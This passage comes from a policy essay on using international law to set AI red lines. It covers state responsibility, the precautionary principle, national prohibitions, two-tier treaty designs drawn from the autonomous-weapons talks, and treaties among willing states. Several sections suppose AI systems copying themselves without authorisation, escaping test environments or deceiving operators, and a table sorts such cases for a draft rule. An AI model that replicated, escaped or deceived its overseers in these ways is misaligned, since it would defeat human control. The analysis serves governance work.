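If the hospital's government brought a claim, it would first have to show that another state was responsible. Under the general rules, a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An AI company that builds a model for the market is doing neither, so the claim would have to target the other state's own failure to regulate.

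*State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a state's responsibility for wrongly using military AI from its responsibility, before deployment, for failing to ensure that a system it develops or buys complies with international law. The pre-deployment responsibility is the one that matters for red lines, but it is firmest for armed forces, which a government commands, and much less certain for a private laboratory that a government only licenses or taxes.

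Proving causation is the next obstacle. Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, points out that machine-learning systems are often opaque, which creates new difficulties in proving what caused a harm and which state should answer for it. If a model has copied itself several times, the claimant may also have to establish which copy did the damage and where it came from. Chesterman proposes minimal transparency rules so that people can always trace an AI system's actions back to a person, company or state. Without something like that, even a well-established duty would be hard to enforce.

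Timing is also a problem, because state responsibility mostly decides who pays after a wrong. Supporters of a red line on loss of control want one because they think the harm could be irreversible, and nobody could collect damages for that.

#### The right to life and the precautionary principle

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for a duty that applies earlier. They combine two sources to argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

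One possible legal basis is the right to life. Its ban on arbitrary killing by governments covers only the state's own agents, so the argument relies on the state's positive duty to protect people from threats to life, including threats from private companies. Druzin and colleagues treat the right as customary law that binds every state. They also see a practical benefit, because human rights courts and committees already accept complaints, while there might be no court with jurisdiction over a claim based on precaution alone. They expect campaigners to follow the example of climate litigation.

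That example is mixed. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland's climate policy was too weak, though under the right to private and family life. On the same day it rejected a claim by young Portuguese people against 32 states besides their own, largely because the claimants did not live under those states' jurisdiction. A person in Nairobi or Lisbon who feared an American or Chinese model would face the same objection.

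The states that matter most are the least exposed to such claims. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has ratified it but does not accept complaints from individuals. If the right binds them only as customary law, no human rights court can enforce it against them.

The other source is the precautionary principle. Under its best-known form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle developed in environmental law, and Druzin and colleagues argue that it has spread to health and dangerous technology. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible without knowing how likely they are, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They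 put extinction by AI in the last group, and think the principle applies even to that group.

The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that no international court had yet recognised it as a general or customary rule, and at least one scholar argues that it applies only to the environment. But in 2011 the seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal noted a trend towards accepting it as customary law.

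The substance of the precautionary principle is also disputed. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the dangers speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, who makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he would accept a large margin of safety with less evidence, as long as governments choose the cheapest measures that work. This is a good reply to the claim that precaution is always irrational, but it doesn't settle which measures are cheap enough, and a halt to recursive self-improvement would be about the most expensive.

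The principle looks more useful for helping a government defend its own red line than for compelling others, such as the United States or China, to adopt one. A country that barred a dangerous model from its market might face a complaint under trade law. WTO judges have accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from respected sources, which would help the country defend its ban.

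### What national laws already forbid

A treaty can also build on rules that many countries have at home. Schwab and colleagues examined whether national practice could provide a basis for AI red lines and concluded that it largely could not. Their method gives the conclusion some weight. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions using the same search terms, and recorded a rule as absent only after completing the search. An AI model proposed much of the coding, a researcher checked every entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

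The researchers counted guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills as well as binding law. They normally left out rules that covered AI in general without addressing the risks of general-purpose systems, but they counted any provision on loss of control or on help with weapons of mass destruction, however it was worded. Even with this broad search, they found only one prohibition on such weapons among 127.

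The campaign's six domains cover just 43% of those prohibitions. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. More prohibitions address loss of control than weapons, but nearly three quarters of those on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, where the texts are almost all guidance and strategy. The only binding provisions the study found there are two data-protection rules in Dubai's financial free zone.

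Prohibitions are most common where a country had a suitable law to extend. Making or sharing sexual images of children, for example, was a crime long before AI could generate them. The law already specified whom it covered and who enforced it, so legislators only had to amend it. This supports the weapons campaigners' instinct that an existing legal basis makes a ban easier to get.

It isn't proof, because there are at least two other explanations. Legislators may have acted first on harms that were already happening. Also, none of the twenty jurisdictions has a frontier developer, so they had little reason to forbid capabilities that companies create elsewhere.

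Existing laws are also limited by the purposes they were written for. Several countries route reports of serious AI incidents through channels made for fraud, data breaches or cyberattacks. Schwab and colleagues point out that a duty to report fraud applies when there is fraud, not when a model fails. A model that deceived its operators without leaking data or stealing money might not trigger any report. The chemical and biological weapons conventions have the same defect when applied to AI, since they were written to catch people who want weapons.

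According to the study, governments could act without waiting for a treaty. Many have a prohibition without a means of detecting breaches, or a testing institute without power to act on its findings, and a small amendment could link prohibitions to testing. The Dubai free zone did this in 2026, when it set up a certification scheme for prohibitions it had written in 2023. If enough countries did the same for loss of control, negotiators would have national practice to copy, which they now lack.

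### Existing law as an argument against a treaty

The legal basis has also worked against the campaign in Geneva. Because the ban on indiscriminate weapons is well established, governments that oppose a treaty can say that the law has no gap. The United States argued this in November 2026, and the same reasoning is behind the wish at the Review Conference for a text that would mainly "clarify" the law.

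In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang (2025) starts from the same articles of Additional Protocol I but reaches the opposite conclusion, that existing law is not enough. The rules on distinction and indiscriminate attacks assume that people control the weapons. Chang argues that as autonomy increases, a weapon may become more effective while it gets harder to ensure that its use is lawful. The even split among SIPRI's experts also suggests that existing law is not enough.

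Texts that clarify existing law can be useful. A statement that predictability is a legal requirement would have given campaigners something to hold governments to. But a government that agrees only to clarify the law can object that any new prohibition goes beyond it.

Among the AI red lines, this is most likely to happen with weapons of mass destruction. A delegate could accurately say that two conventions already ban biological and chemical weapons and that resolution 1540 already requires every country to outlaw helping private groups to acquire them. A declaration that "existing obligations apply to AI" would then seem the natural outcome, and governments could probably agree on one quickly. But it would leave out what existing law lacks, which is a duty to test models before release and a threshold for how much help is too much. Participants who want to attach this red line to the existing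 treaties should expect this argument, because their own proposal also relies on existing law.

For offensive cyber operations, too, a text that only restated existing law would barely address what companies may build. International law already forbids states to use AI to cause physical harm abroad, and hacking is a crime in most countries.

Existing law is sometimes enough. Chesterman thinks governments can deal with bias and product safety by applying human rights law and product liability to AI.

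Opponents of a prohibition on loss of control can't claim that existing law already covers the problem, so they have to argue that it isn't real or isn't urgent. When California considered a bill on frontier models in 2024, an industry group dismissed it as "speculative fiction about imagined threats" (quoted by Druzin and colleagues). Governments can still make that argument, but the test incidents of 2026 have weakened it. It also depends on evidence, which can change, whereas the claim that existing law suffices can be made however the machines behave.

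The lack of prior law therefore helps a little. Drafters of a red line on self-replication would not inherit a definition written for shells or germs. They could include peacetime duties for companies from the start and make them apply before any harm occurs. Nobody could object that the text goes further than the law it is meant to clarify.

The disadvantages are larger, though. Without an existing duty, a government that refuses a red line on self-replication is only declining a new obligation, which states routinely do without embarrassment. Rules written without existing law to build on are also easy to get wrong. Chesterman cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, an early law on a new technology. Read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse.

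The general duties could fill some of this gap, but they carry the same risk as the weapons law. If lawyers persuaded governments that the right to life or due diligence already obliges them to control dangerous AI, a government that wanted no treaty could agree and then argue that a treaty was unnecessary. Druzin and colleagues come close to making this argument when they write that, if such an obligation exists, "the basic legal framework would be in place".

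The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 draws on old principles but prohibits more than they do. Its preamble invokes humanity and the public conscience, as the Martens clause does, and the principle of distinction. Its operative articles go further and ban all anti-personnel mines. A treaty on loss of control could likewise cite the duty to prevent harm abroad as its reason and still contain prohibitions that nobody could derive from that duty.

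## Whether a regulated tier brings more states on board

A treaty on loss of control could go well beyond existing law, as the Mine Ban Treaty did for mines, but it would bind only the governments that joined it. In the weapons strategy, the regulated tier is supposed to persuade more governments to join. A government with a modern navy would refuse a ban on all autonomous weapons because its navy would have to give up the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. It could accept a treaty that bans only the worst weapons and lets the navy keep those guns under conditions, so support would widen while the ban on the worst weapons stayed clear.

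A regulated tier can bring more states on board only if some opponents object to how much a treaty would ban rather than to binding rules as such. It is worth adding only if the prohibition tier still bans something that states might otherwise build.

### The states that changed position on weapons

Lists of states from 2018 and 2025 show which ones changed position. Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) listed 28 states that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons and 12 that did not support a new treaty. Brazil read out its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties to the CCW, and three observer states joined it. The 39 parties praised the rolling text for following the two-tier approach and said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

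| Position in November 2018 | Parties that joined the 2025 statement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a ban | Austria, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama, Peru | 13 |
| Did not support a new treaty | Belgium, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden | 5 |
| On neither list | Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Norway, Switzerland and 14 others | 21 |

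The regulated tier is not why the thirteen states joined. They already wanted more than it offers, and some of them compromised to join. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, in May 2013.

The 21 are harder to interpret. By 2018, thirteen of them had spoken in the debate without taking a side, and eight had not spoken at all. The promise that useful weapons would stay legal may have persuaded some of them, but seven more years of news about armed drones may have had as much effect.

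That leaves five states that clearly changed sides, and four of them had softened before anyone had worked out the compromise that was supposed to attract them. When Stop Killer Robots (2019) updated its list of opponents that October, only eight states remained, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden were no longer on it. *Human Rights in Conflict Situation* (Torogul kyzy, 2025), a master's thesis that follows the Geneva working papers year by year, dates the two-tier idea to about 2021. The campaign had also changed the list's heading from states that "do not support" a treaty to states in "firm opposition", so part of the drop may be a matter of wording.

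Germany's papers show that in 2017 it thought existing rules were enough. By 2020 it argued that humanitarian law "does not provide all the answers" on how much autonomy to allow, and that states needed to agree on limits. The two-tier approach gave Germany a way to express a view it had already reached.

France offers the best evidence that a regulated tier can bring states on board. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* reports that it joined Germany in opposing binding rules and offering a political declaration instead. Stop Killer Robots (2020) still listed France as a firm opponent in March 2020. France and Germany proposed a two-tier approach in 2021, and by 2025 France was ready to negotiate.

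### What the converts accepted

Four of the five converts set out their terms in a joint paper. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) offered only the near-empty ban on systems "completely outside human control". They described weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law as already "de facto prohibited", so by their own account the ban would not require them to give up anything.

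They accepted much more in the regulated tier. Commanders and operators would have to understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. Commanders would set limits on targets, time and area, and a person would have to approve any substantial change to the mission. States would investigate credible reports of violations. Some duties had exceptions. For example, the ability to switch a weapon off was required "unless technically not feasible".

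Instead of a treaty, the seven wanted the experts to recommend commitments that each state would put into practice at home. Reaching Critical Will (2022) reported that France was also supporting a non-binding proposal led by the United States at the time, and hoped for a code of conduct within the year. Even in 2025, France and Germany agreed only to negotiate "an instrument", which might or might not be binding. Belgium moved furthest, from opposing a treaty in 2018 to joining six other states in 2026 in proposing to negotiate a protocol within a year.

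Seven of the twelve opponents from 2018 stayed out of the 2025 statement: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted the two-tier structure, since they had all put their names to draft articles that combined prohibitions with regulations. According to Reaching Critical Will, the American delegation told the experts in 2022 that they could make progress on the two-track approach, but it wanted the result to be non-binding. Allowing more weapons could not win over a government that objected to a binding agreement.

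In 2021 Russia's delegation rejected the tiers themselves, calling it unacceptable to divide weapons artificially into "bad" and "good" ones according to certain states' political preferences. It also feared that hasty bans would hold back peaceful research.

The number of opponents has not fallen either. Torogul kyzy cites a monitoring project that listed twelve states against a binding instrument, the same number as in 2018. Six of the original opponents had left the list, and Belarus, Estonia, India, Japan, North Korea and Poland had joined it. The two lists asked slightly different questions, and some of the newcomers may have only made an old position public. Still, it is hard to conclude from the lists that the regulated tier reduced opposition.

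### What the boundary cost the ban

Critics of the two-tier approach argue that it moves the dispute to the line between the tiers, where states that want the weapons can keep narrowing the prohibition tier until it bans nothing. They also fear that a treaty regulating most autonomous weapons would legitimize those weapons. Acheson (2022), in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems*, reported both worries from one meeting of the experts. Ireland complained that "weapons that are illegal are illegal" was not an adequate result. Pakistan warned that rules for reducing the risks of autonomous weapons gave the impression that armies could use them lawfully, which nobody had yet established.

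Some policymakers think a modest agreement would close off the chance of a stronger one, while others value even a non-binding text as a step towards later law. Blanchard reports these views in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, drawing on interviews with government representatives that he and a colleague conducted for SIPRI.

The record since 2022 mostly supports the critics. As more states endorsed the two tiers, the bans got weaker. The draft elements that 42 states endorsed in 2025 did not prohibit weapons that target people. Article 36 called such a prohibition critical for protecting civilians and thought the gap was unlikely to close soon (*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). A year later the experts also removed the references to predictability. Campaigners lowered their demands too. Human Rights Watch wanted a total ban in 2012,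 but in September 2026 it called the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework" and urged states to adopt it as it stood or in a stronger form (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The regulated tier was not the only reason the ban shrank, though. It shrank mostly for the sake of Russia and the United States, which insisted on many of the later cuts and had the power to do so under the consensus rule. Neither then agreed to negotiate a treaty. Four of the five governments that did come on board had themselves proposed a narrow ban in 2022.

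### Three designs for AI

The campaign against autonomous weapons began by seeking a total ban, and a regulated tier was a way to permit some of those weapons. Nobody proposes to ban all AI, and a short treaty that prohibited two or three things would leave chatbots, translation and medical software legal. For most AI, a regulated tier would therefore add duties to systems that the ban would not cover, and a government that dislikes regulating its companies could see that as a reason to stay out.

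| | Prohibited | Allowed under conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Eight practices, such as social scoring | "High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants; the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025) | The largest training runs; research that advances towards superintelligence | Medium-sized training runs |
| Government statements on AI (2026) | Nothing | Whatever each government chooses to implement |

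#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed two-tier law on AI. Its prohibition tier bans uses such as harmful manipulation and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Its high-risk tier covers systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, schooling and border control. The companies that make these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most other systems face light duties or none. The Act excludes military uses.

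The boundary between the tiers caused trouble, as critics of the weapons approach would predict. Software that infers people's emotions is banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, and is generally high-risk elsewhere. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but national governments wanted their police to keep it. The final text largely moved the practice into the regulated tier by allowing police to use it for three purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent attack, normally with permission from a judge or an independent authority.

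The Act's history also suggests that a regulated tier can put governments off. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They objected to the conditions, not the bans. All 27 governments eventually approved the Act, but it needed only a qualified majority, so a government that held out risked being outvoted. States negotiating a treaty don't face that pressure. None of the Act's eight banned practices concerns self-replication, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, and it deals with powerful general-purpose models entirely through conditions.

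#### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit AI training by the amount of arithmetic used, counted in floating-point operations, since more arithmetic generally makes a more capable model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, and the draft explicitly protects narrow applications such as self-driving cars. To allow verification, no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

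A limit on training compute is far easier to check than "meaningful human control", but it has to be very low. The draft would ban training from about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU begins to impose its heaviest duties on general-purpose models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. Every leading AI company would have to stop training new frontier models, so the ban would be broad and the regulated tier limited.

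A fixed line would also restrict less over time. The drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a run at the initial banned level with one too small to need approval. The drafters would therefore restrict research as well. The boundary disputes would probably move there, since a government would have to decide which machine learning papers bring superintelligence closer and which only make ordinary software cheaper.

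The draft relies on more than the regulated tier to bring states in. It starts with the United States and China, which would govern it through an executive council. Other countries would join because of those two countries' influence, to gain security and access to AI infrastructure, or under sanctions. The drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

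#### The government statements

The statements that governments issued on AI in 2026 prohibit nothing. Even so, fewer than half of the countries at the Spanish summit on military AI endorsed its non-binding plan, and the United States and China were not among them. Dropping the bans is evidently not enough to win over a government that does not want international rules.

### A two-tier rule for self-replication

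Self-replication shows more clearly what a regulated tier could do for an AI red line, because almost nobody wants AI systems to copy themselves without permission. A two-tier rule might read:

1. **Prohibited.** No one may cause or allow an AI system to copy itself to another computer and run there, unless a named person has authorised that copy in advance and the computer's owner has agreed.
2. **Allowed under conditions.** A developer or evaluator may have a system copy itself as a test if the computers are cut off from outside networks, a named person can shut down every copy, and the team logs all copies and deletes them afterwards. The team must notify a national authority before the test, and within a day if a copy gets out.

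The rule bans an event, whereas the Global Call's example would ban developing a system capable of it. States would have to bind their own agencies to the same rule. Most of the arguments would be about cases like these:

| Case | Tier on a plain reading | The likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself between two sealed machines in a laboratory | Regulated | How to prove that the machines are sealed |
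| The laboratory left a connection open by mistake, and a copy escapes | Unclear | Whether breaking a condition of a test also breaks the ban |
| A company's AI agent runs its servers and starts more copies of itself when demand rises | Prohibited, unless someone authorised each copy | Whether one general permission covers them all |
| An agent opens ten more sessions of the same model through the provider's normal service | Unclear | Whether it has copied itself if its weights never moved |
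| A system trains a smaller model on its own answers | Unclear | Whether a successor counts as a copy |
| A criminal tells a downloaded model to spread to hacked computers | Prohibited, since the owners did not agree | Whether the company that published the weights "allowed" it |

The ban's effect would depend mostly on what counts as "authorised". If a company's managers signed a blanket permission each year for their systems to make copies "as needed", no copying on the company's own computers would be unauthorised, and the ban would prohibit as little as one on weapons "completely outside human control". Governments with large AI companies would have good commercial reasons to prefer that reading, because cloud services constantly start and stop copies of models. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring each authorisation to state how many copies are allowed, on which computers and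 for how long. A data centre could meet that requirement with a standing limit, and a system that exceeded the limit would be in breach.

The incidents that AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 happened during tests, so treating every failed test as a minor breach of conditions would put the most likely kind of escape in the weaker tier. But if every failed test counted as a breach of the ban, evaluators might stop testing. A reasonable compromise would treat an escape as a breach of the ban but reduce the penalty for a team that reported it within the day.

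The regulated tier in this example probably would not persuade more states to join. Its purpose differs from the one it has in the weapons strategy. It is included because a ban alone could be read to forbid the experiments that show whether a model can replicate, and because the tests give a national authority a reason to be in the laboratory.

### Bans without a regulated tier

States have tried both designs on landmines. The CCW's 1996 protocol, which regulates most mines and bans a few, has just over 100 parties, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits all anti-personnel mines, has about 160 parties, including France, Germany and Britain, but none of those six. The total ban attracted more states, but the ones with the most reason to refuse joined only the two-tier protocol. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland,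 all neighbours of Russia, have since left the Mine Ban Treaty.

The nuclear ban treaty is a more extreme case of the same pattern. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids having, using or threatening to use the weapons. More than 70 states have joined it. Its supporters argue that it stigmatises the weapons, and that countries without them need not wait for permission from those that have them. The treaty has the clarity that the Geneva texts lost, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

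The older Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly every state as a member, including five nuclear powers. It made a large concession by letting those five keep their weapons for the time being. It also offered everyone else help with nuclear energy, under inspection, in return for giving up the bomb. This regulated tier benefits the states that sign, which may explain the treaty's wide membership better than the permission to keep weapons does. The draft agreement on superintelligence similarly promises members access to AI infrastructure.

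A pure ban on frontier AI by countries without frontier companies would have some advantages over the nuclear ban, because those countries are also customers and could refuse to let a company sell a prohibited system in their markets. But they could do nothing about a model that the company kept for its own use, and the danger from recursive self-improvement lies in that internal use.

The ICRC cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions as proof that states can ban or restrict the worst weapons. Bruun counts the chemical weapons treaty among the existing two-tier agreements because it combines a ban with restrictions. It lets industry go on using dangerous chemicals, but companies must declare certain ones and admit inspectors. These inspections of permitted activity do much to make the ban credible.

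Supporters of a red-lines-only agreement want to limit it to the few prohibitions that every government could accept, whatever its views on regulating AI. This is reasonable, because governments differ greatly on how to regulate AI companies, and each duty in a regulated tier could give a government another reason not to sign. A government with no AI law could still agree that no system should copy itself without permission. On self-replication, a red-lines-only agreement may well get more signatures than a two-tier one.

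A treaty containing only the bans that every state would accept would not get far beyond self-replication. A ban on models that help people build biological weapons needs a threshold and someone to run the tests, and both belong in a regulated tier. Such a treaty would also leave out whatever the leading states want to keep, and the red line on recursive self-improvement would require them to give up the most. States could agree on a short ban first, with only the duties needed to detect breaches. For self-replication, those duties would be little more than giving notice of tests and reporting escapes.

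A red line on recursive self-improvement needs another kind of concession, because keeping ordinary AI legal offers nothing to a government that wants that research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests making the limits temporary. Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear ban, and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. Governments' views on AI are likely to change faster than their views on other subjects, so they may refuse an agreement they cannot get out of, or break it later.

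Finke therefore recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The short notice would reassure a government worried about being overtaken by a country outside the agreement. It would also let any major power restart its research within a few months, so the arrangement would suit a government afraid of the technology much better than one mainly afraid of its rivals.

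## Who has to agree: consensus, majority votes and treaties among willing states

The talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. Supporters of a prohibition can seek agreement in a body that works by consensus, as they did in Geneva, or win a majority in the UN General Assembly. They can also write a treaty with only the willing states.

| Route | Who can stop it | Whom it binds | Record on weapons |
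|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus body, such as the CCW | Any member | States that accept the protocol | Five protocols since 1980, none on autonomous weapons |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting | Nobody | Four resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, each with more than 150 votes |
| Treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the group | States that join | Landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 |

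Supporters can also combine the routes. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty on the last day of a UN conference. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, Russia never signed, and the United States signed but never ratified. If the Geneva experts finish a good text by 2028 and one state then blocks it, the others could take it to the General Assembly too. But the experts also need consensus to produce that text.

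The Assembly can also call a treaty conference by majority vote. It did so for nuclear weapons in December 2016, and the conference adopted a treaty banning them the following July.

### How the mine and cluster munition treaties left the CCW

In May 1996 the CCW's parties finished revising their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Delegates completed the text in Oslo in September 1997, in less than three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and did not sign after the other delegations refused.

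Ten years later, states took the same path with cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter dozens or hundreds of smaller bombs. Many of these fail to explode and lie in the ground like mines. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 governments there committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008.

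In Just Security, Docherty presents this "Oslo Process" as a model and credits its success to four features: participants had to accept the goal before taking part, they set a deadline of under two years, their rules allowed voting, and they admitted survivors and campaign groups. The participants never voted, but Docherty thinks the possibility of a vote was enough because nobody could threaten a veto.

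| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to adopted text | Just under 12 months | 15 months |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties now | About 160 | About 110 |
| Powers outside | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States | The same six, and Brazil |
| Withdrawals | Five states, 2025–26 | Lithuania, 2025 |

The absent powers still influenced the texts. Many of the governments that adopted the cluster munition treaty in Dublin were American allies that expected to fight alongside American forces. The treaty therefore lets its members take part in joint operations with states that still use the weapons. Without that clause, some NATO members would probably not have joined.

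In 2011 the United States and others proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned older cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. About fifty states objected that it would legitimise weapons they had already outlawed. The proposal failed under the consensus rule, which this time helped the supporters of a ban.

### What the two treaties changed

Members of the mine and cluster munition treaties have largely done what they promised. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries making them has fallen from more than fifty to about a dozen. By 2022, parties to the cluster munition treaty had destroyed 99% of their stocks, about 178 million bomblets.

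The effect on states outside the treaties is less certain. Docherty attributes some of their restraint to stigma. She wrote in May 2023 that the United States had used cluster munitions only once in twenty years, in Yemen, and that NATO states had refused to send any to Ukraine. But that July the United States began supplying them, and in November 2024 it agreed to send anti-personnel mines as well. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, had been using both weapons in Ukraine since 2022. The stigma seems to have lasted only until an outsider had a strong military reason to ignore it.

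The same war led members to leave both treaties. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. The five withdrawals from the mine treaty took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, and all five governments cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine, also a party to the mine treaty, could not leave because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension.

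These departures are the best evidence for the usual objection to treaties among willing states. Five democracies that had been bound by the ban for years, two of them for more than twenty, gave it up because a neighbour had never accepted it. Most members have stayed, though, including nearly all of those where mines did the most harm to civilians.

### Doing the same with autonomous weapons

After the November conference, many campaigners concluded that the CCW had been given enough time. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules elsewhere. Nunn had argued in a February essay for the Lieber Institute that waiting for consensus can mean accepting the least ambitious result that the most reluctant states will tolerate.

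A breakaway process would start from a stronger position than the earlier ones. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, about twice as many as began the Oslo Process. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven states that proposed quick negotiations in the CCW, were also in the small group that ran the Oslo Process. Without Russia and the United States in the negotiations, drafters could restore the ban on weapons that target people and the language on predictability.

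But the 98 have not said they would negotiate without the major powers, and some would probably refuse. A government that wants a treaty because it fears Russian or Chinese drones gains little from one that neither country signs. Chesterman observes that governments have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments on these weapons as they have become more able to deploy them. He adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its cause, which makes it harder to build a stigma against the weapons.

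Autonomous weapons are also spreading beyond governments. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some of them, unlike nuclear weapons. Treaty members could outlaw private possession and stop their companies from exporting the parts, which would help even if no major power joined. But a drone that a gang can assemble from commercial parts is much harder to keep out of a country than a tank.

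Some of the earlier success would also be hard to repeat because mines are physical objects. Inspectors could count 55 million mines as members destroyed them, and engineers can map a minefield and clear it. Nunn points out that targeting software spreads through doctrine and supply chains and leaves no such object behind. A member could keep an autonomous mode in its drones and switch it on in wartime.

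If the aim is a clear rule that most states accept, a treaty among willing states looks better than two more years of consensus talks. It would do little, at least at first, to restrain the armies with the most autonomous weapons. Governments can pursue both, since the Geneva group will meet until 2028 anyway, and the parties to the CCW kept discussing cluster munitions for three years after Dublin.

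### A red-lines treaty without the United States or China

A treaty among willing states suits landmines because each new member adds to the benefit. When Mozambique gave up its mines and cleared its fields, its farmers were safer whatever Russia did. Frontier AI is different because an engineered virus or a runaway model would not stay in the country that refused to sign. Also, very few countries have much to give up, since most of the companies at the frontier are American or Chinese.

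If every country except those two joined a treaty, it would therefore have far more members than the CCW but cover very little frontier training. It would still have some use, because members would control their own markets, networks and data centres.

| Red line | What members could enforce | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Make hosting companies find and shut down unauthorised copies on members' territory | The security of the American or Chinese developer, and copies on computers elsewhere |
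| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Keep untested models off the market | Downloaded weights, and anyone building a weapon in a non-member state |
| Systems that nobody can shut down | Require a working off switch in services sold to members | Models that companies use only internally |
| Recursive self-improvement | Forbid it in data centres on members' territory | Nearly all the research that worries people |
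| Autonomous weapons without human control | Bind members' own armed forces | The largest military programmes |

The treaty would help most against self-replication, because an escaped model could end up running in a member state, and least against recursive self-improvement, the red line the campaign now puts first.

Adding either the United States or China would make a big difference. If only the United States joined, the treaty would cover the leading companies. But Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, so an ability that members had renounced might appear in China within a year. If only China joined, the treaty would restrain the country in second place but not the leader. Neither government is likely to accept either arrangement, and an agreement between the two alone would be worth more than one among all the other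 countries.

Supporters of a treaty without them have several replies.

#### Closing the market

Members could refuse to buy from companies that cross a red line. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked partly this way. Its members had to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside it, so a producer that stayed out lost customers. Every state eventually joined, and Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

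An AI treaty could go further and make access to members' markets depend on how a company behaves everywhere, including with models it never sells. In principle this would cover internal research, which an ordinary ban on sales would miss. But members would need to inspect laboratories in countries that had not signed, or rely on the companies' own accounts of their work there.

The threat would also have to be credible. The United States supported the ozone treaty from the start, but in this case members would be threatening American companies over the American government's objections. Companies can also withdraw their models first. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about its rules. A government whose hospitals and offices run on a foreign model would find it hard to cut that model off, and this will get harder as people rely on AI for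 more of their work.

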